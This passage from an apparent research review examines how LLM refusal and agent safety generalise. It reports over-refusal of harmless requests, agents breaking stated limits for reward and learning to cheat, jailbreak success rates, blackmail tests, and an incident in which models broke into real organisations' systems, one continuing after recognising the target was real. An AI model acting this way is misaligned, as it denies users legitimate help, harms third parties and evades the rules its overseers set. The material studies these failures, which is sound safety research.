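| Teuken 7B | 4.62 | 8.95 | 11.11 |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70 | 11.70 | 1.56 |

The XSTest figures are probably too low. A rate of 4.22% is impossible with 250 questions, because it would mean about 10.5 refusals. But every XSTest rate in the audit matches a whole number of refusals out of 450, the size of the full test including its harmful questions. If Al Hasan and Biswas divided by 450, Llama 3 8B refused 19 of the 250 harmless questions (7.6%) and Teuken refused 50 (20%).

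Al Hasan and Biswas report almost no correlation on OR-Bench (−0.032) between how often models refuse harmless requests and how often they comply with harmful ones, and conclude that a model's refusal rate is essentially no guide to its compliance with harmful requests. That result depends heavily on Airavata, a model that did badly on both. Without it, the correlation in their published results is about −0.38, so models that refused more harmless requests tended to give fewer unsafe replies, although with so few models this could be chance. Measurement error may also hide a relationship. Two judges agreed almost perfectly on which models over-refuse (a correlation of 0.990) but much less on which give unsafe replies (0.356).

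The safer conclusion is that a model can keep both kinds of error low. Qwen 2.5 7B made few errors of either kind, while Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size, refused about 14 times as many harmless requests. All the models are older than today's leading ones, so the rates themselves may be out of date.

### Refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues tested directly whether refusals attach to the harmless parts of harmful requests. They call these parts refusal triggers and extracted them from the training data in three steps:

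1. Have GPT-4o list the harmless events in a harmful request.
2. Have it rewrite the request, changing only what is needed to remove the harm.
3. Put the new request to GPT-4o, and start again if it does not answer.

The researchers then trained a version of Llama 3 whose refusal behavior had been removed. It refused 3.63% of the triggers before this training, all of them after training on harmful requests alone (α = 1), and 71.37% after training with α = 0.2.

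Rewording the triggers made little difference. When GPT-4o changed the words but kept the same events and actions, the trained model refused 70.56% of the reworded triggers. It refused 64.26% when GPT-4o could drop one element, and 45.38% when GPT-4o could drop any number of them. The model therefore seems to have learned to refuse based on content much more than exact wording. In a separate test with Llama 2, the everyday requests that the model refused were closer to the triggers in its internal representations than the everyday requests it answered.

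As a remedy, Xue and colleagues propose using the triggers as the harmless half of the training data. The data then pairs "retrieve documents from an office" with a refusal when the user plans a theft and with an answer when the user has permission, so the phrase no longer predicts refusal. The researchers compared 248 harmless examples of this kind with about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions.

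| Llama 3, share of requests (%) | Before training | With Alpaca examples | With trigger examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5 | 57.22 | 21.11 |
| School mathematics refused | 0 | 95.75 | 0.99 |
| Hard OR-Bench requests refused | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.71 | 1.36 | 7.95 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 84.55 | 0.00 | 2.12 |

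The trigger examples greatly reduced over-refusal, using about one ninetieth as many harmless examples. Xue and colleagues write that refusals fell below their level before training, but in this experiment they stayed above that level on all five tests with harmless requests. The model also answered more harmful requests than it did after training with Alpaca.

The comparison overstates the new method's benefit, because the model trained with Alpaca refused nearly everything. Mathematics problems for schoolchildren have little in common with harmful requests, so triggers alone are unlikely to explain a refusal rate of 96%. The comparison under reinforcement learning was fairer. With Alpaca examples, the model refused 98.48% of the hard OR-Bench requests but no mathematics problems, and trigger examples lowered the OR-Bench refusal rate to 57.09%. The loss of safety was also clearer, as the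 share of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests that the model answered rose from 8.22% to 25.33%. Xue and colleagues identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miss refusals worded differently.

The best evidence for their explanation comes from varying the examples. When they built the harmless half from looser versions of the triggers, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21.11% to 54.56% with one element dropped, and to 60.34% with more dropped. Harmless examples thus help most when they share their content with the harmful ones, as expected if the aim is to break a correlation.

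### Harmful aims that are not stated

The opposite error occurs when a request has a harmful aim but lacks the usual signs of one. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested two safety-tuned models with 7 billion parameters. Neither model fulfilled any request whose harmful aim was explicit. When the models had to infer the aim, 18% of one model's replies and 45% of the other's were unsafe.

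The safety training partly carried over to cases where the model had to infer the aim, since about 66% of the original model's replies in those cases were unsafe. But the training also raised refusals of XSTest's harmless questions from 1.6% to 41.2% in one model and 36.4% in the other. Making a model more cautious overall would therefore not solve the problem, since these models already refused many harmless questions while still fulfilling some harmful aims.

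Misunderstanding the request doesn't seem to be the main cause. Other models in the study nearly always worked out harmless aims of comparable difficulty, but they often did not refuse when the aim was harmful. This is similar to a composition gap, because a model can infer an aim and can refuse a harmful aim that is stated outright, but fails when it has to do both. Longer reasoning reduced the number of unsafe replies but did not eliminate them.

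### One reply for many requests

Refusals are also unusually uniform. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) collected replies from two models to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening began about 1% of replies to harmless instructions but over 20% of replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama 3 8B's replies to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

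Zhang and colleagues tested what a model learns from such replies by training it to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject, or a safe reply written for each request. The training data also included harmless requests. Within about 100 training steps, the model reproduced the fixed refusal almost perfectly, both for the harmful requests it had trained on and for new ones. It learned the unrelated sentence just as quickly. When trained on replies written for each request, it did not settle on a single reply.

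Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fixed refusal is a narrow behaviour with little connection to what the user asked. The experiment supports this for the content of the reply, since a sentence about anything else would have worked equally well. It provides less evidence about when the model refuses. To give the same sentence in response to new harmful requests, the model must either recognise them or give it in response to every request. The learning curves can't distinguish between these possibilities because they covered only harmful requests.

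The narrowness matters because later training can remove the refusal behaviour. After safety training with fixed refusals, Llama 3 8B gave harmful replies to 41.86% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. This rose to 79.83% after further training on 10,000 harmless instructions. When the safety training instead used replies that explained the harm in each request, the rate rose from 35.07% to 60.61%. Explanations therefore made refusal more durable, but most replies were still harmful after the further training.

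### More than matching words

Some models don't simply refuse questions that contain bad words. Many of XSTest's harmless and harmful questions differ by only a few words, so a model that relied on alarming vocabulary would do badly on one set or the other. But in 2023 GPT-4 fully answered 91.6% of the harmless questions and refused all but one of the harmful ones. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, Qwen 2.5 72B refused none of the harmless questions and gave no unsafe reply to the harmful ones. The Qwen result is weaker evidence because XSTest has been public since 2023 and may have been in Qwen's training data.

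Refusal also transfers to harmful requests outside the training data. Xue and colleagues chose training sets that did not overlap with their tests, although many of the topics probably did. The model they trained with trigger examples answered only 2.12% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, down from 84.55%. It also refused fewer than 1% of mathematics problems, so it had clearly learned to separate some kinds of request. The model they trained with Alpaca examples is poor evidence of transfer because it refused almost everything.

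Together, the results suggest that models refuse requests that they represent as similar to other refused requests. This similarity covers more than shared words, which explains why refusal extends to reworded and new requests. But requests with similar representations can have different aims. A model may represent a harmless request about an office filing cabinet as similar to one about burglary. It may also fail to represent a request with an unstated harmful aim as similar to any refused request.

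More refusal examples might not fix every failure of the second sort. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) hypothesizes that some harmful compliance comes from a model being too willing to accommodate users, rather than from gaps in its refusal data. The paper also found that making a model less sycophantic (less inclined to tell people what they want to hear) did not prove it had become safer.

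### Training on reasons

Kim and Kim tested whether models refuse more selectively when they learn the reasons for refusing. They trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. The requests stayed the same, but the replies differed in whether they contained a stock refusal, an explanation or both. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Reply to harmful requests in training | XSTest harmless questions answered | AdvBench harmful requests answered | MaliciousInstruct harmful requests answered |
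|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the stock refusal nearly doubled the share of harmless questions that the model answered. Just moving it to the end raised the share from 39% to 60%, although the text given to the model was almost the same. This may be because a reply that opens with a refusal fixes the choice between refusing and answering at the first word, whereas a reply that opens with reasons lets the model base that choice on what it has already written about the request.

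The model answered 80% of the harmless questions when the reasons named the requested act, but 66% when Kim and Kim replaced mentions of the act with phrases such as "this kind of behavior". A general warning about illegality fits almost any harmful request, so, like a stock refusal, it does little to make the model's answer depend on the details of the request.

Safety declined slightly (last column of the table). On four harder sets of harmful requests, however, the model trained on reasons alone answered 20% on average, compared with 21% for the model trained on both refusals and reasons. The results also show that refusal generalizes well beyond the requests in training, since all these models had only 256 safety examples.

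Zhang and colleagues did not find the same benefit. Their model trained on explanations refused about as many of XSTest's harmless questions as the one trained on fixed refusals. Kim and Kim removed every refusal phrase from their explanations, while Zhang and colleagues asked a model to analyse the harm and respond accordingly, which may have left some of these phrases in. This might explain the different results, but nobody has tested it.

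### Training on principles

Developers can go further and train a model to apply whatever principles they give it. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, had models write a draft, criticise it against a list of principles and then revise it. They drew 8 to 15 principles at random from a pool of 125 for each training example, so the models could not succeed by learning one fixed set of rules. Lake and Baroni's training on invented grammars works similarly.

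On principles absent from training, a language model acting as judge preferred the trained models' replies to the original models' in 82.5–94.7% of comparisons, although both had the principles in their prompts. The trained models also did better on medical and financial principles, two areas the training had not covered, but less consistently. On financial principles, the judge preferred the trained Mistral 7B in only 51.5% of comparisons, too close to half to count as an improvement. The judge favoured the trained models somewhat more often than human raters did.

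The training changed how the models refused far more than how often they refused. Refusals without any explanation or alternative fell from 18.1% to 7.5% of all refusals, while the total number of refusals barely changed, from 3,224 to 3,179. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, direct requests succeeded 7.5% of the time both before and after training when the prompt contained no principles. The ability to apply new principles therefore improved without a matching improvement in recognising harm. That ability could still help when a request doesn't state its aim, because a model may find the aim when it reviews its own draft, but this would need a separate test.

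## Safe conduct by agents on tasks they were not trained on

An agent is a model that acts over many steps, for instance by filling in forms on a website or calling other programs. In conversation, the safe reply to a harmful request is often a refusal, but an agent usually has to finish a legitimate task (one feature) while following a rule (another feature).

Suppose an agent has learned to warn the user before saving personal data in a customer account, and can also create records for new sales leads. It should give the same warning before saving a lead's phone number. If its training never included the warning with sales leads, it may create the record correctly but omit the warning. A test that checks only the finished record would miss this failure.

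### Safe and unsafe teachers

In imitation learning, a student model learns to choose the same actions as a teacher. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of students on the same tasks. One student imitated a safe teacher, which carries out the task within safety requirements. The other imitated an unsafe teacher, which carries out the task and ignores those requirements but doesn't try to cause harm. They then measured how closely each student matched its teacher on the training tasks and on new ones.

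They argue that safe conduct carries over to new tasks less well than ability does, partly because of how developers train models and partly because of what safety requires. The right way to do a task changes with the task, but the safe way can change much more abruptly. If a driver's destination moves by one street, the shortest route usually changes only slightly. But if the driver must avoid a closed district, the same move can switch the best route from one side of the district to the other.

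### A theorem about control

Slutzky and colleagues prove a version of this claim for a simple problem, in which the agent must keep a system close to a resting state:

next state = A × state + B × action + D × disturbance

The state is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds. The matrix A determines how much of the current state carries over to the next step, while B and D determine the effects of actions and disturbances. A task is a matrix Q, which sets the penalty for each departure from rest. A fixed matrix R sets the penalty for acting.

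For each task, the teacher has a controller K, a matrix that turns any state into an action. The unsafe teacher's controller is best for random disturbances that average to zero. The safe teacher's is best against the worst possible disturbances of a limited total size.

The student has to learn which controller goes with which task. Slutzky and colleagues measure how abruptly the controller changes between tasks with the Lipschitz constant:

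Lip(K) = the largest value of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ over all pairs of different tasks

If the constant is 2, the controllers for two tasks that are 0.1 apart differ by at most 0.2. If it is 40, they can differ by 4, so a student that has mastered one task may be badly wrong about the other. The theorem gives a lower limit for the safe constant:

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(K_unsafe)

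Here ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ are the largest factors by which A and B can stretch a vector, and ‖R⁻¹‖ is large when some actions carry a small penalty. The alignment factor α is at most 1, and it equals 1 when the part of the state that persists most is also the part that actions move most strongly and with the least penalty.

With α = 1 and ‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖ = 1, the theorem's factor is 1/(6‖A‖). If the state is a single number, A is also a single number, a, and the exact ratio of the safe controller's constant to the unsafe controller's is (1 + a)/a. This is because both controllers change fastest for tasks whose weight q is close to zero, where the strength of the safe controller is q/(1 − a) and that of the unsafe controller is about aq/(1 − a²).

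| ‖A‖ | Factor guaranteed by the theorem | Exact ratio for a one-number state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.3 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 0.5 | None | 3 |

When ‖A‖ is 0.05, the safe constant must be at least 3.3 times the unsafe one. At 0.2, the guaranteed factor is below 1, so the theorem doesn't establish which constant is larger. At 0.5, the formula would give 0.33, but the theorem doesn't apply because its proof requires ‖A‖ to be below about 0.26 with these values. The last column shows that the guarantee is far from tight. In simulations of random systems, Slutzky and colleagues found that the safe constant was consistently larger, even when the systems didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

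However, a large constant doesn't always make a mapping hard to learn. In the one-number system with a = 0.05, the safe controller's strength rises from 0 to 0.05 as the task's weight goes from 0 to 0.0475, then stays at 0.05 for every weight up to 1. The large constant comes from less than 5% of the range, and a student could easily learn the rest. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that the constant is only a stand-in for difficulty, so the claim that safe conduct carries over less well rests on their experiments.

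### From simulated drones to customer records

Slutzky and colleagues compared safe and unsafe teachers in the control problem, a simulated four-rotor drone, and software for managing customer records. For the control problem and the drone, the error is the squared difference between the agent's action and the teacher's, divided by the squared size of the teacher's action. For customer records, the error is the share of the agent's actions that differ from the teacher's.

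| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks (%) | Error on new tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem | Safe | 0.022 | 40.2 |
| Control problem | Unsafe | 0.014 | 0.34 |
| Drone | Safe, avoids no-go areas | 0.006 | 1.4 |
| Drone | Safe, copes with outside forces | 0.007 | 1.9 |
| Drone | Unsafe | 0.003 | 0.25 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

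In every setting, the two kinds of student did about equally well on training tasks, but the safe teacher was much harder to imitate on new ones. Poor learning of the training tasks can't explain this. In another version of the control problem, students received the exact controllers for 64,000 tasks. The safe teacher's student matched these controllers more closely, with an error of 0.01% compared with the other student's 0.13%. But on new tasks its error was 12.7%, about 89 times the other student's.

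The drone result also fits the view that models can handle only the combinations covered by their training. Each drone student received the current state and the target position, but no map of the 25 no-go areas. It could learn where those areas were only from the safe teacher's flights to 30 training targets, and those flights might have given it little information about a no-go area on the way to a new target.

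#### Warnings in a customer database

The customer-records experiment is closest to how companies use language models. It had 30 tasks, such as creating an account with a specified name, phone number and state. Slutzky and colleagues used 24 for training and held back six, chosen at random. They gave each task nine sets of details, some deliberately invalid.

The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The safe version had seven rules in its prompt, such as notifying the user before saving personal data and warning them before entering a phone number that doesn't have ten digits. The student, the small model Llama 3.2 1B, learned from the teacher's actions and was never given the rules.

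On new tasks, error rose by only about one percentage point for the unsafe teacher's student, so the ability to do the tasks carried over well. It rose by more than nine points for the safe teacher's student.

By a rough estimate from the number of steps, errors on warnings alone could account for nearly all of the difference between the two students. The safe teacher took 2,673 steps to do the work that the unsafe teacher did in 2,349, so about 12% of its actions were extra, presumably mostly warnings. If the safe teacher's student did everything else as well as the other student did, it got about 22% of the extra actions wrong on training tasks and about 91% wrong on new tasks.

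The experiment doesn't show how often the student broke a rule, because an action counted as correct only if it matched the teacher's exactly. A sensible warning in different words counted as an error, and new tasks may call for warnings with new wording.

The student also had to infer the rules from examples, whereas a deployed agent often has them in its instructions. Slutzky and colleagues did not check separately that the student knew each rule, so strictly speaking the result isn't a composition gap.

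They conclude that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough to make agents safe, and suggest looking for representations that simplify the relationship between a task and its safe execution. The evidence for the first claim is limited. They studied only imitation, their language-model student was small, and 24 training tasks are few. The theorem covers coping with disturbances in a linear system but does not cover no-go areas or written rules. A larger Lipschitz constant also means only that a student may need more training tasks, not that no number of them would be enough.

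### Practice with stated rules

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, got more encouraging results by training an agent that could see the rules as it practised. Shen used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on tasks where the agent can gain by breaking a stated rule. In one task, the agent completes jobs partly by sending requests to an outside service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the software does not enforce the limit, so the agent can complete more work by exceeding it. Every task can also be done within the rules.

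One version of the agent learned from the task reward alone, and another lost a fixed amount for any violation:

reward = task reward − λ × violation

Here "violation" is 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point and 0 otherwise. In principle, the penalty makes compliance the best strategy if λ is larger than the most an agent can gain by breaking a rule. If the best rule-breaking strategy earns 0.95 and the best compliant strategy earns 0.70, λ must exceed 0.25, and Shen set it to 1.

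On the request tasks with a restricted limit, the starting model finished the job without a violation in 72.9% of attempts. Training on the task reward alone lowered this rate to 25.0%, while training with the penalty raised it to 91.7%. When the instructions allowed more requests, the agent trained with the penalty used the extra allowance in 93.8% of attempts, and it did more useful work than the starting model, so it had not simply become more cautious.

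In new tests, Shen reworded the limit, set it at other levels, and replaced the overall limit from training with a separate limit for each account, so that requests left over on one account could not be used on another. The penalty-trained agent still did well. With separate limits, it broke the rule in 15 of 96 attempts, compared with 33 for the starting model and 78 for the agent trained on the task reward alone. Only three of its attempts earned more by breaking the rule than any compliant strategy could.

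#### Where transfer weakened

In other tests, the trained agents faced a different kind of task. In a release task, the agent completes some computations and publishes the result with a valid test report and approval. Partway through, the owner changes the rules, so an old report or approval may no longer count even though the work is still correct. Shen also wrote versions of this task for four settings, with different descriptions and tool names but the same computations and checks.

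| Completed without a violation (%) | Starting model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release task | 67.2 | 53.1 | 89.1 |
| Release task with changing permissions | 42.2 | 45.3 | 56.3 |
| Warehouse | 77.1 | 52.1 | 87.5 |
| Finance | 56.3 | 33.3 | 83.3 |
| Manufacturing | 58.3 | 35.4 | 83.3 |
| Public services | 27.1 | 33.3 | 45.8 |

The agent trained with the penalty had practised only with limits on resources, so its score of 89.1% on the release task is good evidence that safe conduct can carry over to a different kind of rule. The result in public services is less encouraging. The work and the rules were the same as in the warehouse version, and the agent completed all of the work in both, but it broke a rule in more than half of its attempts in public services, compared with an eighth in the warehouse.

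The setting therefore affected whether the agent followed the rules but not whether it could do the job, which resembles the failure that Slutzky and colleagues describe. The starting model showed an even larger drop between the same two settings, so the penalty training neither caused nor removed the weakness.

Transfer also weakened when, in the release task, the owner withdrew permissions and later restored them in a different form. The agent trained with the penalty completed 36 of 64 attempts safely, compared with 29 for the agent trained on the task reward alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

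The separate tests don't measure the same difficulties as the combined one, so the penalty-trained agent's shortfall on the combined test may not be a composition gap. That agent kept to separate account limits in 84% of attempts and completed the ordinary release task safely in 89%. If the errors were independent, it would have done both in about 75% of attempts, but it did so in 56%. The same calculation predicts 10% for the other trained agent, which managed 45%. A proper baseline would test each requirement by itself within the release task.

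In one test, training with the penalty did not reduce violations on new tasks. Shen trained an agent with the penalty on a single task, repairing software and publishing valid evidence of the repair. The agent broke no rules in 48 restricted attempts at that task. On new tasks that involved allocating a limited budget, it overspent or otherwise broke the rules in 39 of 62 attempts, the same number as the starting model. An agent trained on the task reward alone did worse than both, breaking the rules in 46.

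One possible reason is that an agent can often renew a report with a few more steps and still finish all its work, whereas keeping to a budget can mean leaving useful work undone. An agent that has learned to check its evidence may not have learned to accept getting less done.

#### When the penalty comes too late

Training on the task reward alone can also teach an agent to break rules on new tasks, even if breaking them raises the reward in only a minority of training tasks. When violations raised the reward in a quarter of Shen's training tasks, the agent eventually committed reward-raising violations in 97.9% of its attempts at restricted request tasks.

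Adding the penalty after an agent had learned to cheat only partly reversed the cheating. After continued training with the penalty, the agent committed 34 violations in 48 attempts at request tasks, compared with 44 after continued training without it. Developers would therefore do better to train for compliance from the start.

### Why the two studies differ

Shen's results count against the strongest reading of Slutzky and colleagues' claim, that safe conduct hardly carries over to new tasks. But the two studies differ in too many ways to show which training method is better. Shen's agent had the rules in its instructions, learned from its own attempts and lost reward for each episode with a violation. Slutzky and colleagues' student saw no rules and had to copy each of a teacher's actions exactly.

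The simplest way to separate these causes would be to repeat the customer-records experiment with the seven rules in the student's prompt, and count violations as well as mismatched actions. If the student then gave the right warnings on new tasks, it would mainly have had trouble inferring the rules. If it still left them out, it would have trouble applying a known rule to a new task, and researchers could test whether practice with a penalty helps.

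### Tests that were not sealed off

Three real incidents partly fit the idea of an unfamiliar combination. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), three of its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the machines online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the disclosure the same day, drawing on Anthropic's post.

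The models had been told that nothing was real, but they had access to real systems, a combination that a correctly configured test should never produce. They also had their usual safety training. One model wrote in its reasoning that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. It could evidently connect the rule to the task, but it misjudged whether the rule applied.

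A different model's behaviour was closer to a failure to follow a rule in an unusual setting. In all four runs that affected one organisation, the model eventually recognised that the target was real and continued anyway. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. A newer research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and of its operations than to a failure of alignment, and regards the models' mistake as arguably reasonable. It also cautions against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. The incidents are weak evidence about rare combinations because false instructions could mislead even a model that handles unfamiliar combinations well. Researchers could test this in a sealed environment by varying the instructions and the signs of a real target separately.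 If a model facing a realistic target stops when its instructions are accurate but continues when they are false, the false instructions are the more likely cause of the mistake.

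## Whether capability gaps predict safety failures

Tests of ordinary ability are plentiful, so developers would benefit if the results also predicted safety failures. The results could predict differences between models, if models with smaller composition gaps have fewer safety failures. That would help developers choose a model. They could also predict failures within one model, if safety fails on the same combinations of features as ability does, which would help developers decide which combinations to test.

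Capability gaps can predict which models are less safe without predicting which combinations cause a given model's safety failures, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose one model fails an ability test on 100 of 1,000 combinations and a safety test on 10, while another fails them on 200 and 20. The weaker model is also less safe, but in both models every safety failure could occur on a combination that passed the ability test.

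### Comparisons between models

No published study seems to have compared composition gaps with safety failures across many models. The closest evidence is about general capability, an imperfect substitute because two models with the same average score can have very different gaps.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and reduced them to one capability score per model, using the direction in which the models differed most, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, set up so that higher meant safer.

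| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to bypass refusals | −0.31 |
| Model-written jailbreaks (TAP) | Same | −0.43 |
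| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.675. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one, which they call safetywashing.

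The jailbreak tests are the closest to the refusals discussed earlier. More capable models did slightly worse on them, but with only 26 models, the correlation of −0.31 could be due to chance. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlate with capability while scores on tests of how models tend to behave do not, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

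Some safety scores track capability because of how they are calculated. For example, researchers test whether a model's confidence is justified using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time scores 0.21, while one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time scores 0.0475. Lower is better, so the second model scores much better, even though both models' confidence matches their accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while calibration error, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 0.20.

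#### Later checks

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran a similar check on newer models and on tests of agents. They combined scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, into a capability score and compared it with three kinds of behaviour. They later added more models for two of these behaviours.

| Correlation with capability | 20–21 models from 2024–25 | 40–41 models |
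|---|---|---|
| Completing retail tasks | 0.60 | not tested |
| Not blackmailing or leaking in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 |

Capability predicted whether an agent finished its work, but it did not consistently predict whether the agent behaved safely. Both safety correlations changed when more models were included, though the changes were small enough to be due to chance. The developer seemed to matter more for safety than capability did, since safety differed considerably between developers even among models with similar capability scores.

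*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies.

Capability also can't predict "safety" as a single quantity, because safety benchmarks for the same concept often rank models quite differently. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found this when they ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, ranked models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias. Ren and colleagues had found the same kind of split within BBQ, where the correlation with capability was 0.77 on questions where the text gives the answer and −0.37 on questions where it doesn't. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

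These studies give little reason to expect models with a smaller composition gap to behave more safely, but they can't rule it out. Correlations across small sets of models are also unreliable. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. With about 20 models, they had a good chance of detecting only correlations of roughly 0.62 or more. A study of composition gaps would need about 85 models to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3.

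### Ability and safety across languages

Language is a good test case for whether capability gaps predict safety failures within a model, because researchers can translate the same exam question and the same harmful request and compare the results with English. A harmful request in another language can also be a rare combination of familiar features. The language may be common in pretraining and the type of request common in safety training, even if the two seldom appear together in safety training.

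Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, describe models that are safe in widely used languages but much less so in others, even after training meant to close the gap. Their remedy adds a second term to the safety training:

total loss = safety loss + λ × consistency loss

The consistency loss is lower when the model represents translations of the same prompt in similar directions. For two languages, the method stacks the two representations, each scaled to length 1, in a matrix. If they are an angle θ apart, the matrix's singular values (the amounts by which it stretches space in different directions) are √(1 + cos θ) and √(1 − cos θ). The loss is low when the first is much larger than the second. With the method's temperature set to 1, the loss is 0.69 for directions at right angles and 0.22 for identical ones.

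The method needs translated prompts but no translated answers. Bu and colleagues report that it improved safety and made it more consistent across ten languages, with limited effect on general ability. If so, the models were already capable enough in the weaker languages to behave more safely. However, a test of general knowledge might not detect an improvement in how well a model understands harmful requests.

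*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety training in English alone did not make models safe in other European languages, even for the same kinds of harm. Training in several languages could improve safety without lowering scores on Global MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test. Safety transferred better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech, as one would expect if transfer depends on how similarly a model represents the two languages.

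#### Recognising harm and acting on it

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, examined where refusal breaks down. They tested three models with 7–9 billion parameters in 23 languages, grouped by their share of a large collection of web text. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the best-represented languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the least-represented group. In that last group, the models also refused 9.8% of harmless requests.

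Aziz and colleagues then calculated a harmfulness score from each model's internal state, using a direction learned from the best-represented languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one. So the models' internal states usually contained some information about which requests were harmful, even where the models often failed to refuse. But scores were lower overall in the least-represented languages, and fewer harmful requests reached the range in which the models refuse.

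They corrected for this by setting a new threshold for each language from 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, and strengthening or weakening the harmfulness signal accordingly. The correction raised the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points, and MMLU scores held up. This is good evidence that safety can improve without any new ability, although many failures remained.

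*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) instead emphasises the weak connection it reports between prompts in such languages and a model's English representations of safety. The two findings are compatible, since a weak safety signal can still put most requests in the right order. The disagreement is over whether the weakness of the signal or the threshold for acting on it matters more. If the signal is weak because the model understands the language poorly, the capability gap and the safety failures share a cause.

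#### How large the drops are

In recent models, the average drop in safety outside English is often small. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares safety scores in English with scores on a combined set of four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower on the combined set. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped the most, from 0.65 to 0.53. Because English makes up a quarter of the combined set, Gemini 2.5 Flash must have averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages. Two DeepSeek models scored slightly higher on the combined set than in English.

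*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human ratings, also found that safeguards in other languages tend to lag slightly behind those in English, with the gap varying by type of harm. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tested whether replies were suitable for children. Several smaller models scored much lower in some languages than in English, while several stronger models matched or exceeded their English scores. Small models usually lose more ability outside English too, so this pattern is consistent with capability gaps and safety failures having a common cause.

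By contrast, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that 22 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in any other language tested. Models are usually most capable in English, so low capability can't explain this.

#### The same models on both kinds of test

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) comes closest to answering whether capability gaps predict safety failures, because it tested the same ten models in the same ten languages for both ability and safety. It measured ability by accuracy on 500 Global MMLU questions, and safety by the share of attacks that drew out harmful answers. Across the 100 pairs of model and language, higher accuracy tended to go with lower attack success (correlation −0.47).

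This correlation could arise because some models are better at everything or because some languages are harder for every model. The paper therefore subtracted each model's average and each language's average to test whether a model that is unusually weak in a language, given its own level and the difficulty of that language, is also unusually unsafe there. The correlation fell to −0.03. With so few pairs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.2, but a strong relationship is unlikely.

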